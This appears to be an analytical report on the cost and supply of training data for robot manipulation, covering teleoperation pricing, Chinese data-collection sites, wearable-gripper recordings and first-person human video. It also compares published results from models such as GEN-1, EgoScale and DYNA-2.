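Published data can also contain unnoticed errors. The Qwen-RobotManip team found that 81% of the recordings from one type of arm in RoboMIND, an open dataset, failed a test of whether the commands matched the arm's movements, according to CAICT. Good suppliers exist, though. The head of a Beijing data-collection base told 中国新闻周刊 that one especially demanding customer had looked all over the country before returning to buy more than ten times as much. This is the seller's account, but a repeat order is better evidence of quality than a list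 of accepted hours.

Suppliers struggle to spread the cost of a recording over several buyers. Each buyer may want particular lighting, backgrounds or movements, and an exclusive contract can prevent the supplier from selling the recording to anyone else. Robot recordings are even harder to resell, because they are worth less to a buyer with a different robot. Ten developers who each want 10 million exclusive hours have to pay for 100 million hours between them, even if they all need similar data.

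### The bill for 10 million and 100 million hours

The prices below are for usable hours, converted at 6.8 yuan to the dollar. The previous section estimated a need of 4 million to 130 million hours, a range that includes both totals.

| Method | Yuan per hour | 10 million hours | 100 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation, reported cost at a large site | 275 | $0.4 billion | $4 billion |
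| Teleoperation, market price | 500 to 1,000 | $0.7 to 1.5 billion | $7 to 15 billion |
| Teleoperation, AgiBot's average output | 3,990 to 4,800 | $6 to 7 billion | $59 to 71 billion |
| Video, simple, market price | 100 to 300 | $0.15 to 0.4 billion | $1.5 to 4 billion |
| Video, captured and processed | 600 to 800 | $0.9 to 1.2 billion | $9 to 12 billion |

An hour of fully processed video costs about as much as an hour of teleoperation. Video is much cheaper only if it needs little processing or the buyer can process it more efficiently. These costs don't account for how much a robot learns from an hour of each.

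A well-funded company could obtain ten million hours by any method except teleoperation at AgiBot's average output. A hundred million hours would be a huge purchase for robotics. Lichtenberg, citing the data firm Dealroom, reports that venture investment in humanoid startups had reached nearly $12 billion by the end of November, more than double the previous full-year record. The startups also have to pay for engineers, factories and computers out of that money.

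For a large technology company, the cost looks more manageable. ByteDance plans to spend 200 billion yuan ($28 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to TechNode, quoted in Observatory Agent Phenomenology (2026), a news digest. The 60 to 80 billion yuan for processed video is 30% to 40% of that one-year budget, which covers more than language models. But it exceeds the roughly $7 billion a year that willdepue estimates AI labs spend with outside data vendors. 易 cites a Zheshang Securities forecast that spending on robot data collection will grow from 2.1 billion yuan in 2026 to 174 billion in 2030, including 103 billion for first-person video. At 600 to 800 yuan an hour, 103 billion would buy about 130 million to 170 million hours in a single year. The forecast assumes rapid growth in demand, so it isn't evidence that the demand will appear.

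The need could also be much larger. *具身智能训练面临数据瓶颈* (方, 2026) reports that Tan Ping, a professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, suggested a billion hours at a conference in November. That much processed video would cost about $90 billion to $120 billion, which few companies could justify before robots earn money.

Robots and buildings should cost less per hour of data as the industry grows. Adding a second shift alone would nearly halve the robot's cost per hour, since a robot loses value with time rather than use. Recording equipment is also improving. Maxinsights' newest headset has four cameras, down from six in the previous model, partly to save money.

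The largest saving for video would come from processing, because software can take over more of the annotation. If processing costs fell tenfold, an hour of finished video would cost 150 to 170 yuan, and 100 million hours would cost about $2.2 to 2.5 billion. Nobody has shown that costs will fall this far, but comparable software for labelling text and images has improved quickly.

The operator's time is much harder to reduce. Teleoperation takes one person per robot, working in real time, so even a site that wasted nothing would pay 21 to 26 yuan in wages for each hour of data. A site could get closer to that minimum by rejecting fewer takes, but not by adding robots.

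Varied data may even become more expensive. 易 expects the price of ordinary housework footage to fall as suppliers flood the market, while footage of complex tasks and rare settings sells at a premium. A developer that already has a million hours of table-wiping will want the rarer recordings, so the average price it pays could rise even as ordinary footage gets cheaper.

### How many hours a year

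The yearly output of China's training sites is roughly

$$Q = S \times R \times D \times h$$

where $S$ is the number of sites, $R$ the robots at each, $D$ the working days and $h$ the usable hours per robot per day. For 70 sites with 50 robots each, working 300 days at the busy AgiBot station's rate of 0.6 hours, this gives 630,000 hours. With 100 robots at each site and 2.5 hours a day, it gives 5.25 million.

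The number of robots per site is a judgement based on incomplete disclosures, and the daily output is even less certain. Shijingshan's official figure of 6 million "data points" a year works out at 200 per robot per working day, the same as at the AgiBot station. If each data point is a short trajectory of similar length, the centre produces about 18,000 hours a year. But its team leader estimates that a third to a half of an eight- to ten-hour shift is usable, which would give 80,000 to 150,000 hours a year. The two estimates may refer to data at different stages of checking.

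CAICT expects the sites' combined output in 2026 to be on the order of 10 million hours, but warns that not all the data they can collect will be usable for training. To reach 10 million hours with robots alone, each of the 70 sites would need 100 robots, each producing nearly five usable hours a day. The figure probably includes recordings made without robots, or is what the sites could produce at full capacity.

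The existing stock of data also points to a lower output. The head of the Beijing data base puts real-robot data at several hundred thousand hours and thinks it might reach a million by the end of the year. But Xinghaitu (also called Galaxea AI) wants to collect a million hours of real data this year and 10 million over three years, according to Gasgoo's *The Second Half of Embodied AI* (2026). A reasonable range for current teleoperation capacity is **0.6 million to 5 million usable hours a year**, and the true figure is probably towards the lower end. This range covers only China, but the known sites elsewhere are too few to change it much.

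Capacity for first-person video is larger and can grow faster. JD.com plans to collect an average of 5 million hours a year, and Maxinsights could collect 5.4 million at its peak monthly rate. Together they could produce about 10 million hours a year, although JD.com hasn't yet shown that it can meet its target, and the data from either company could be of poor quality. Collecting 100 million hours would take a decade at that rate, or less than three and a half years if capacity doubled every year.

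That kind of growth is plausible for video, because a supplier can expand by handing out more cameras. Maniformer had produced 20,000 sets of recording equipment by the end of August. Recording 100 million hours of teleoperation in a year would take about 130,000 robots at 2.5 usable hours a day, or more than 550,000 at the busy station's rate, each with its own operator. Even a buyer with enough money would have to wait for factories to build the robots and for sites to train the operators.

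## Replacing robot demonstrations with wearable grippers

Wearable grippers let people record demonstrations without a robot, which avoids the main obstacle to expanding teleoperation. Generalist AI built its collection of half a million hours largely this way. When a developer adapts a policy to a task, one to three hours of this data seem able to replace one hour of teleoperation. Nobody seems to have measured this ratio for pretraining, which needs far more data.

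### Recording motion without a robot

Many current devices follow the design in *Universal Manipulation Interface* (UMI; Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2024). The design is a 3D-printed gripper with two soft fingers, which a person opens and closes with a trigger. Its only sensing device is a GoPro camera. Software reconstructs the gripper's path from the video and the camera's built-in motion sensor, and uses printed markers to measure how far apart the fingers are. These measurements become the action labels. Parts for a pair of grippers cost about $740, while Leju's humanoids sell for about $45,000 on average.

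The recording is useful only if the robot's images and movements roughly match the recorded ones. Chi and colleagues therefore put the same camera and fingers on the robot, which makes the images almost identical. They also described each motion relative to the gripper's current position, so the policy doesn't depend on where the arm stands. When they used fixed coordinates instead, the robot set a cup on a saucer in 5 of 20 attempts, down from all 20.

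Timing also has to match. The hand-held gripper records images and motion together, but a robot takes time to process an image and move its motors, so the team measured these delays and had the robot send its commands early. Without this correction, success at tossing objects into bins fell from 87.5% to 57.5%. A person can also reach places that a particular robot can't, so software has to filter out those recordings. The cup policy succeeded on a different arm in 18 out of 20 attempts, and both failures occurred when a joint reached its limit.

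Force is harder to match. *FOMI* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a gripper that works like a pair of scissors, so the user can feel how hard it is squeezing. People collected 29% more successful demonstrations with it than with UMI on tasks such as moving fragile chips without breaking them. But the device doesn't record the force, so a policy can learn it only indirectly.

People record demonstrations faster without the robot because they see the object directly, feel the contact and don't have to wait for a machine to follow. With Shen and colleagues' device, novices made 17.8 successful demonstrations in ten minutes by hand and 8.4 when they used it to steer a robot. Two other studies found a roughly threefold advantage. In *HuMI* (2026), which covers humanoids, users recorded 60 valid demonstrations in 15 minutes without the robot and 18 with it. In *SEED-UMI* (2026), which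 uses a hand exoskeleton, the counts were 52 and 18.

A gripper is also easy to carry to new places. Three people working with Chi and colleagues recorded 1,400 cup demonstrations at 30 locations in 12 person-hours. The resulting policy succeeded 72% of the time in two new places, where a policy trained only on lab recordings never succeeded.

### GEN-0 and the data limit

In November 2025, Generalist AI announced GEN-0, a model pretrained on 270,000 hours of data, and declared that robotics is "no longer limited by data". The company had pretrained versions of the model on different amounts of data, adapted each to 16 sets of tasks, and measured how well it predicted the next action. The error followed a power law:

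$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

$L$ is the prediction error on a task after post-training, and $D$ is the number of trajectories in the pretraining data. The exponent $\alpha$ determines how quickly the error falls as data increases, so ten times as much data divides the error by $10^{\alpha}$. The fitted constant $D_c$ is the number of trajectories at which the error would be one.

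*HiFi-UMI* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of realistic exponents. The team pretrained a policy on 4,000 hours of their own gripper data and tracked its error during a single pass through the data. The exponent was 0.268 for recordings like those in the training set but only 0.095 for ten unseen tasks. At those rates, ten times as much data would cut the avoidable error by 46% on the familiar kind of recording and by 20% on the unseen tasks. Cloth folding improved more slowly than the other unseen tasks, and textile folding made up less than 1% of the training footage.

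Generalist's formula has no floor, or minimum error, so it implies that enough data would remove all error. That can't hold indefinitely, because two people folding the same shirt move differently and no policy can predict every difference. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RDT2*, trained models on more than 10,000 hours of gripper data from over 100 homes and fitted a law with a floor, the kind researchers use for text. In their fit, ten times as much data removes about 40% of the error that depends on data. Laws with and without a floor can agree over the measured range and still diverge at a billion trajectories, the amount for which Generalist predicts its error on handling clothes.

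Model size also matters. Generalist's one-billion-parameter model soon stopped improving during pretraining, which the company calls ossification, while its six- and seven-billion-parameter models learned more from the data. Size, rather than data, limited the smallest model.

Generalist compared eight pretraining datasets from three outside suppliers. Workers recorded specified tasks for some datasets, chose what to do for others, and did something in between for the rest. The datasets led to similar errors, but one supplier's datasets led to both the lowest and the second-highest. What workers record may therefore matter as much as the choice of supplier.

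The ranking of datasets also depended on the measure. On two of three groups of tasks, the dataset with the highest prediction error scored best at keeping the policy from taking actions unlike the demonstrator's. Generalist thinks a dataset with both traits can help later reinforcement learning, so a buyer can't rank suppliers by prediction error alone.

This evidence doesn't show that data has stopped being the binding constraint, because Generalist hasn't published a comparison between spending more on data and spending more on anything else. Its larger models still improved with more data, and its best GEN-0 policies, which reached 99% success in some cases, used the full pretraining set and more than 550 hours of task-specific data. A fairer reading of the claim is that the supply of data no longer depends on how many robots a company can run. Even if each gripper hour were worth a full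 robot hour, half a million hours would be only an eighth of the 4 million at the low end of the earlier estimate for a general policy.

### GEN-1: an hour of robot data per task

GEN-1, announced in April 2026, is better evidence that grippers can replace teleoperation. Generalist pretrained it on more than half a million hours of recordings from wearable devices, with no robot data at all. The company then adapted it to each task with about one hour of robot data. Generalist charted three tasks, whose averages match the 19% and 64% that it reports for the older approaches:

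| Task | GEN-0 design without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The rise from 19% to 64% is strong evidence that skills learned from wearable devices carry over to robots, since GEN-0's pretraining also contained no robot data. The rise from 64% to 99% is harder to attribute to data. Generalist roughly doubled the pretraining data, but it also used more compute, changed the pretraining method, and added reinforcement learning and human guidance. Generalist doesn't say whether the hour of robot data includes the robot's practice during reinforcement learning.

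Long runs without a failure support the claim of high reliability. A robot that packs 100 phones in a row without failing has a success rate of at least 97%, with 95% confidence, and one that packs 1,800 blocks in a row has a rate of at least 99.8%. These calculations assume that Generalist didn't pick the best of many runs.

Generalist chose the tasks and keeps its data private. The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026) attributes the results to the company and mentions no independent test. Generalist also acknowledges that some tasks it tried fell short of a 99% success rate, and that others would need a higher rate than that to be useful.

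### GEN-1.5: a single demonstration

By August, the company had reduced the data needed for adaptation much further. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a model that can attempt a new task after one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. The demonstration goes into the model's 30-second memory, and its weights don't change. Across ten tasks, the model succeeded 59% of the time. Ten training steps on five minutes of data per task (about 50 demonstrations) raised the success rate to 83%.

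A person using hand-held grippers can give the demonstration, so the robot may need no recordings of its own for the new task. In some cases, a demonstration from a simulator also worked, though the pretraining data contained no simulated data.

The ten training steps changed the model's weights by less than 0.15%. This suggests that the model had already learned most of what it needed and the demonstrations mainly showed it which skill to use. Generalist didn't design the pretraining data around the test tasks, but outsiders can't check how closely the recordings resembled those tasks. All ten tasks were short and simple, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. Skills learned from a single demonstration were also more brittle than those learned through further training.

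### Less data per task, but not less in total

GEN-1.5 needs very little data for each new task because it has already learned from a huge amount of data on other tasks. Generalist pretrained it continuously for more than eight months, and prediction error was still falling. The company reports that further pretraining makes adaptation more efficient and that it doesn't yet see where the gains will end. This suggests that more data would still help, which fits poorly with the claim that data no longer limits robotics.

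If a home robot needs 10,000 skills, as assumed earlier, adaptation at one hour per skill would take 10,000 hours of data, or a fiftieth of GEN-1's pretraining data. At five minutes per skill, it would take about 830 hours. The difference matters a great deal to a customer who wants a robot to start work the same day, but it hardly changes the total amount of data once pretraining is included.

Wei and colleagues pretrained a policy on 4,000 hours of data. It learned to insert a remote control into a box better from 800 demonstrations than a policy without pretraining did from 3,200. Recording the 2,400 demonstrations saved would take roughly 8 to 15 hours, so if other tasks saved as much, pretraining would reduce the total amount of data only after about 270 to 530 tasks. Pretraining also raised average success on four tasks by 18 percentage points with the same task data.

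Adapting a robot to its job with a few demonstrations could still reduce the amount of pretraining a useful robot needs. The earlier estimate of 4 million to 130 million hours was for 90% success before any training on the job. If the demonstrations can make up the difference, a developer might start from a policy that succeeds 75% of the time, which would take 0.8 million to 6 million hours according to the same curves. This would work well for a robot that repeats a known job, but less well for one that has to work in unfamiliar kitchens.

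### Levine's case against surrogate data

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, argued against relying on such recordings in the 2025 essay *Sporks of AGI*. He treats hand-held gripper data, human video and simulation as surrogates for a robot's own experience, and compares them to a spork, a compromise that works poorly as both a spoon and a fork.

According to Levine, a model can learn from surrogate data only the behaviour that the surrogate can capture, that the robot can perform, and that the model doesn't identify as belonging to a different setting. This overlap shrinks as models improve, because a more capable model is better at distinguishing the surrogate from the real robot. Developers can hide the differences, but this also removes information that the model could have used to generalise. For example, Wei and colleagues' policies use only images from the wrist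 cameras, although the recordings include a head camera. Levine concludes that surrogate data should supplement robot data, not replace it.

Later results contradict the strongest version of this argument. Generalist's models learned useful skills without any robot data in pretraining. Wei and colleagues also removed robot data from post-training. One of their three models started from a vision-language model that had never learned to control a robot. After training only on gripper demonstrations, it succeeded in 51% of attempts, compared with 54% after training on teleoperation. With 160 attempts each, that difference could easily be chance.

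*Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), which Levine co-wrote, found that human data helped more when models were pretrained on larger and more varied sets of robot data. This is some evidence against the idea that better models benefit less from surrogates. It fits Levine's view that surrogates work best as a supplement, but it suggests that the overlap can grow as models learn more.

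A weaker version of the argument still looks right. GEN-1 needed some robot data to reach 99%, and the successful gripper studies made the robot closely resemble the recording device. Liu and colleagues' policy worked on arms it had never seen, but only with the same model of gripper and camera, and they say its success rate was not high. The evidence is also thinner for five-fingered hands. The best SEED-UMI policies reached 70.0% success, compared with 71.7% for teleoperation, but only after the team used paired recordings to align the exoskeleton with the robot hand. Without that step, success was 57.3%.

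A reader commenting on Levine's essay argued that if humanoids with dexterous hands become the dominant design, two-finger gripper data will be a worse substitute for robot demonstrations than recordings of human hands. That is a serious risk for anyone buying millions of hours of gripper data. Both companies also have an interest in this debate, because Generalist has invested heavily in wearable devices and Physical Intelligence in teleoperation.

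### How many gripper hours replace one robot hour?

The substitution rate is the number of hours of gripper data that give the same gain as one hour of robot demonstrations. Shen and colleagues' experiment makes it possible to estimate this for four tasks. A policy trained on 25 teleoperated demonstrations per task succeeded 70.5% of the time. With gripper demonstrations, success was 59.1% from 50 and 78.4% from 100. If success rises evenly with each doubling, the number of gripper demonstrations needed to match teleoperation is

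$$50 \times 2^{(70.5-59.1)/(78.4-59.1)} \approx 75$$

At the measured speeds, collecting 75 gripper demonstrations takes 42 minutes, and collecting 25 teleoperated ones takes 30. The ratio of gripper to teleoperated data is three to one by number of demonstrations but only 1.4 to one by collection time, because the gripper is faster.

Wei and colleagues used about 3,200 gripper demonstrations per task (10 to 20 hours) and about 300 teleoperated ones (3 to 7 hours). Across all three models, each kind of data led to 297 successes in 480 attempts, so about three hours of gripper data matched one hour of teleoperation. The true ratio could be lower, because the team recorded the teleoperation in the test room and the gripper data elsewhere, which may have given teleoperation an advantage. It could also be higher, because fewer than 300 teleoperated demonstrations might have been enough.

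| Study | Gripper data per task | Teleoperation per task | Success with gripper and teleoperation | Gripper hours per robot hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HuMI*, one task | 22 minutes | 22 minutes | 85% and 50% | Less than 1 |
| Shen and colleagues, four tasks | 42 minutes (interpolated) | 30 minutes | 70.5% each | 1.4 |
| Wei and colleagues, four tasks | 10 to 20 hours | 3 to 7 hours | 62% each | About 3 |

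*TouchBridge* (2026) also found a small difference, with policies succeeding 72.5% of the time after training on 60 converted human demonstrations per task and 77.5% after training on 60 teleoperated ones. Since the human demonstrations were much faster to collect, this too suggests that it takes few hours of them to replace an hour of teleoperation.

A reasonable estimate is that **one to three hours of gripper data replace one hour of robot demonstrations** in post-training, for a robot with a matching gripper and cameras. The *HuMI* result is lower, but it comes from a single humanoid task that was awkward to teleoperate. Using this range for pretraining is an assumption. Gripper data might work better there because it covers more places, or worse because it contains nothing about the robot's arms and motors. A developer could test this by pretraining one copy of a model on gripper data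 and another on the same number of hours of robot demonstrations, then comparing them in new homes.

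## Replacing robot demonstrations with first-person video

People wearing a head camera can film their own hands at work, without a robot or a gripper. Public collections of this video are already much larger than open robot datasets. But the camera doesn't record action data, so developers have to infer the actions. In pretraining, between one and ten hours of well-labelled video seem able to replace one hour of robot demonstrations. Developers still need some robot data, and how they label the video can matter as much as how many hours they have.

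### Three ways to get actions from video

One method is to estimate how the hands moved and translate that into robot motion. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, tracked 21 points on each hand. They also tracked the camera, so that a turn of the head wouldn't look like a movement of the arm. The arm's action is the wrist's motion since the start of the chunk:

$$\Delta W^{t} = (W^{0})^{-1}\, W^{t}$$

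Here $W^{t}$ is the position and orientation of the wrist at time $t$. Software searches for the joint angles that best reproduce the human finger pose on a 22-joint robot hand without bending any joint past its limit.

A two-finger gripper needs only one number in place of all the finger angles. The recipe in *Open-HumanWAM* takes it from the distance $d$ between the tips of the thumb and index finger:

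$$g = \frac{d - d_{\text{closed}}}{d_{\text{open}} - d_{\text{closed}}}$$

The two reference distances come from a closed hand and an open hand, so fingers pinching the edge of a towel give a value near zero, which means a closed gripper. When the towel hides the fingers, the tracking software may produce a plausible but false motion, which the policy then learns.

Another method avoids hand tracking by inferring latent actions, which are short codes for what changed between two frames. In *LAPT-Scale* (Xiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an encoder network compresses the change between two nearby frames into 32 numbers. A decoder network then learns to reconstruct the later frame from the earlier frame and the code. The decoder already has the scene, and 32 numbers are far too few to hold an image, so the code is most useful if it describes the movement. A policy learns to predict these codes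 from human video, then learns to predict motor commands instead when it trains on robot data.

As a check, the team inserted the code from one video into another. The second scene kept its layout, but the hand's motion changed to resemble the first video. This result doesn't guarantee that a code matches an action a robot can perform. For example, a head turn changes almost every pixel, so some of the code may represent the camera's movement.

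Developers can also train one network, called a world-action model, to predict future frames and actions together. To predict how a towel will look a second after someone lifts its corner, the network has to learn something about how cloth hangs. It can learn this from video without action labels, then learn to connect its predictions to movements from a smaller amount of labelled data. The survey *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes one such model, GR-1, which learned to predict first-person video from Ego4D before it learned robot actions.

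Many recent models combine these methods. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used hand motion to label 7,831 hours of video, added 346 hours of real robot data and 77 hours of simulation, and trained one model to predict both actions and frames. The model beat the best earlier method by 5.8 percentage points on one test of dexterity and 1.5 on another, though those comparisons don't isolate the video's contribution.

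### EgoScale: 20,000 hours of hand motion

Zheng and colleagues pretrained policies on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 or 20,000 hours of video with hand-motion labels. They then trained each policy on teleoperated demonstrations of five tasks: rolling up a shirt, taking one card from a deck and sorting it, moving fruit with tongs, unscrewing a bottle cap, and transferring liquid with a syringe. The shirt task had 20 demonstrations and the others had 100 each.

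The average task score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000, with no sign of levelling off. These scores include partial credit, so 0.71 doesn't mean the robot finished 71% of its attempts. In the syringe task, for instance, the robot earns most of the marks by drawing up the liquid and injecting it into the second tube, even if it never throws the syringe away.

Error in predicting human hand motion fell along an almost perfect line when plotted against the logarithm of the hours, $D$:

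$$L = 0.024 - 0.003\,\ln D$$

The paper gives $D$ in hours, but the error would then reach zero at about 3,000 hours, so $D$ is presumably in thousands of hours. If so, the error fell from 0.024 to 0.015 over the experiment and would reach zero at about 3 million hours. The line must bend before then, but five data points up to 20,000 hours can't show where.

The scaling experiment went straight from human video to the five tasks, but learning a new task from one robot demonstration required a middle stage of training on matched human and robot data. People and robots performed 344 tabletop tasks in similar scenes, with the cameras in the same positions, which gave about 50 hours of human data and 4 hours of robot data. Motion trackers and gloves recorded the human movements precisely.

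After this stage, the policy trained on one robot demonstration of folding a shirt and 100 matched human demonstrations, and scored 0.88. With the same amount of data for each of three water bottles, it scored 0.55 at unscrewing their caps. Policies that skipped either the large-scale pretraining or the middle stage failed. *AtomEgo* (2026) describes a similar curriculum, in which a model learns from first-person video, then matched human and robot data, and then robot datasets.

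Four hours of robot data is very little, but the matched human data are harder to collect than ordinary video. Someone has to copy the robot's camera positions and wear tracking equipment, so developers can't get these data from existing footage.

### DYNA-2: a million hours

Dyna Robotics announced DYNA-2 in August 2026 as the first robot foundation model pretrained on more than a million hours of first-person human video, or about 170 years of waking experience. It is a world-action model that also uses hand-motion labels. To measure the effect of scale, Dyna pretrained versions on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 hours with the same mix of sources.

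Before giving these models any robot data, Dyna tested how well they predicted the actions in recordings of 39 robot tasks. The error fell by about 35% between the smallest and largest versions, but most of the drop came between 10,000 and 100,000 hours. Dyna then trained each version on up to 10 hours of robot data for each of 14 tasks and ran it on real robots.

| Hours of human video | Average score on 14 tasks | Turning a lockbox key |
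|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 28% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 45% | 0% |
| 1,000,000 | 53% | 90% |

The lockbox result accounts for most of the last increase in the average. If all 14 tasks count equally, its rise from 0% to 90% contributed 6.4 of the 8 points gained. The other 13 tasks improved by only about two points on average, with ten times as much video. Perhaps most of them had stopped benefiting from more video, or perhaps each task has its own threshold for improvement and several of those thresholds lie beyond a million hours. These explanations would lead to quite different forecasts, and four measurements aren't enough to tell which is right.

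Dyna also tested whether video helps without action labels. It kept 50,000 hours of labelled video fixed and added up to 50,000 hours on which the model only had to predict future frames. The error on unseen robot recordings fell by 65%, while the error on human recordings didn't improve. So predicting frames seems to help the model apply what it learned from human hands to a robot's. With 250,000 hours of labelled video, adding 750,000 unlabelled hours cut the error by only 16%.

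The newsletter topicqueue, in *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, points out that Dyna designed, ran and scored the tests, and has released no model, code or data. However, 27 of the 39 prediction tasks come from a public dataset, so outsiders could partly repeat the test with their own model. The newsletter also describes a similar result from JD.com, whose JoyAI-RA 0.5 model kept improving as human video grew from about 5,300 to 53,000 hours, alongside more than 8,000 hours of robot data.

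### When the labels matter more than the hours

Xiang and colleagues compared three methods of labelling the same video: hand motion, their own latent actions, and the latent actions from *DreamDojo*, a world model trained on 44,000 hours of human video. Every policy had the same design, the same 250 hours of data from the target robot and the same 50 demonstrations per task. The table shows average success on three real-robot tasks.

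| Labels | No video | 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours | 5,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand motion | 55.0% | 58.3% | 75.0% | 55.0% |
| DreamDojo's latent actions | 55.0% | 61.7% | 75.0% | 76.7% |
| LAPT-Scale's latent actions | 55.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% | 85.0% |

Training on 5,000 hours of video with hand-motion labels worked no better than training on no video. A policy trained for longer on robot data alone reached only 53.3%, so extra computation doesn't explain the success of the latent actions.

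Each success rate is based on 60 attempts, so the standard error is around five or six percentage points. Chance in the trials can't explain the 30-point gap between hand motion and LAPT-Scale's labels at 5,000 hours, but it could explain the gap between the two kinds of latent action. The fall from 75% to 55% is less certain than it looks, because results on individual tasks varied widely. With hand-motion labels, success on the cup task went from 50% to 100% and then to 40%, which suggests that repeating the training might give a different curve.

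The comparison also gives latent actions one advantage. Xiang and colleagues trained their labelling network on all 23,300 hours of their video, even for the "1,000-hour" policy. The policies with hand-motion labels did not benefit indirectly from the rest of the collection in this way.

Zheng and colleagues' scores kept rising as they added video with hand-motion labels, up to 20,000 hours, so hand tracking can work at scale. But the results depended heavily on how they described the hand. When they kept only the wrist's motion, the robot often gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too early. Tracking the fingertips helped with some tasks, but small errors led to impossible finger positions. Labels given as robot joint angles worked most consistently.

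Latent actions also depend on how developers train the labelling network. If they train it only to match pixels, the background dominates and small finger movements hardly count. Xiang and colleagues therefore also trained it to reproduce object shapes and the direction in which each part of the image moved. On a simulated benchmark, policies using these labels succeeded 89.3% of the time, compared with 74.2% for policies using labels based on pixels alone.

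*IronMind* (2026), from the robotics division of the carmaker XPENG, shows that even the choice of coordinates matters. Robots usually describe hand positions relative to the torso, but a head camera doesn't show the wearer's torso, so converting the positions requires guessing the posture of the spine. Assuming a straight spine, for example, puts the hands in the wrong place whenever someone leans over a table. The XPENG team instead described all motion relative to the camera. After pretraining on 10,000 hours of human and robot data, their humanoid succeeded in 55.0% of attempts at six unfamiliar tasks, compared with 26.7% after the same number of hours with torso coordinates.

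The amount of pretraining data mattered there too. With camera coordinates, no policy pretrained on 5,000 hours or less succeeded more than 11.7% of the time. Prediction error fell steadily over the same range, so the jump in success was hard to predict from it. The lockbox result looks similar, and both are reasons to be cautious about claiming that a task needs more data than anyone can collect.

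Another choice is how to handle speed, because people move faster than teleoperated robots. XPENG slowed the human recordings down to match. GigaWorld-Policy-0.6 did roughly the opposite, sampling the training data at wider intervals so the robot would learn to work faster.

Much raw video never becomes useful training data. *Open-HumanWAM* started with about 104,000 hours and kept 50,000, after removing clips in which the hands were out of view, the tracking jumped or little happened. Automatic checks removed far less from robot datasets, so a forecast should count hours of video after filtering.

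### Where video helps most

In most of these experiments, performance improved roughly with the logarithm of the hours of video, and the benefit was greatest in unfamiliar conditions. On four tasks with a changed tablecloth and lighting, the *Open-HumanWAM* policy succeeded 67.5% of the time after pretraining on 50,000 hours of human video, and 2.5% of the time without it. Under familiar conditions, Xiang and colleagues' policy and π0.5, an established robot policy, both succeeded in 85% of attempts. When they changed the lighting, the background or the positions of objects, their policy succeeded in 70% to 75% of attempts, compared with 40% to 50% for π0.5.

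The improvement seems to come from variety in the video. *Open-HumanWAM* found that success rose faster when additional hours added new tasks and scenes than when they covered the same ones.

*ZimaBlue* (2026), from JD.com's Joy Future Academy, provides the clearest example of video extending a collection of robot data. The model first learns to predict future frames, then trains on data from many kinds of robot, and finally on data from the robot it will control. The team tested it on tasks that were absent from the training data:

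| Training data | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| 300 hours from the target robot | 36.1% |
| 6,000 hours from several kinds of robot | 46.1% |
| The robot data plus 60,000 hours of video | 66.9% |
| The robot data plus 120,000 hours of video | 77.8% |

Twenty times as much robot data added 10 points, and the video added another 32. This doesn't show that video is better than robot data hour for hour, because the team added far more video and some of the footage showed robots. But few developers could collect 120,000 hours of robot data instead, so the experiment reflects the choice most of them face.

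In *HumanScale*, Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026) pretrained one model on 5,000 hours of human video and another on 5,000 hours of robot data, then trained both on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations. The two models predicted robot actions almost equally well on familiar tasks, with errors of 0.0067 for human video and 0.0071 for robot data. On 25 new tasks, the model pretrained on human video had the lower error, 0.0204 compared with 0.0254.

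The robot data was probably too narrow to be a fair test of robot data in general. Most of it came from a limited range of laboratory scenes, and the error on new tasks stayed at around 0.025 whether the model had 100 hours of data or 5,000. The team also kept the test tasks out of the robot data, whereas ordinary household video probably contains many similar actions. They tested only two models on real robots, the video-pretrained model and one without robot or human pretraining. With unfamiliar objects, the video-pretrained model succeeded 90.0% of the time and the other never succeeded. The claim that video beats robot data is therefore based on prediction error, which is an unreliable guide to success.

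### Force and touch

In September 2025, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that robots won't become dexterous by learning from videos of people. A video shows where a hand goes but not how hard it presses or what the fingertips feel, and Brooks considers touch essential to human dexterity. If Brooks is right, collecting more video won't solve the problem, because video doesn't record touch.

*EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found some evidence consistent with this. The study kept about 350 hours of real and simulated robot data fixed and varied the amount of human video up to about 1,850 hours. The error in predicting a real robot's wrist position was about a fifth lower with all of the video than with 1% of it. Predictions of how the wrist turned and where the fingertips went did not consistently improve. This suggests that video teaches a robot to reach for a towel better than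 it teaches it to take hold of the edge. However, Yuan and colleagues suspect that tracking errors and the differences between human and robot hands explain the lack of consistent improvement, and better tracking could fix the tracking errors without any sense of touch.

Other results count against the strongest form of the objection. Zheng and colleagues' policy received images from three cameras and no touch signals, yet it made progress on separating cards and operating a syringe. DYNA-2 learned to turn a key. A robot can often apply the right force without measuring it, by commanding its fingers to close slightly further than the object allows so the motors supply the pressure. The robot demonstrations at the end of training can teach it how far to close them. This works less well when the right force varies or the margin for error is small, as with a ripe tomato or a tight plug.

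Developers are also starting to record touch, for example with the gloves that Human Archive's workers wear. *Open-HumanWAM* mentions Being-H0.8, a model that learns from human video and touch together, and *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* mentions DexTacWAM, which predicts contact at several fingers as well as future frames. Gloves could answer Brooks's objection for new recordings, but they can't add touch to the hundreds of thousands of hours already recorded. They also make each new hour more expensive, and the robot needs comparable sensors in its own fingers to use the signals.

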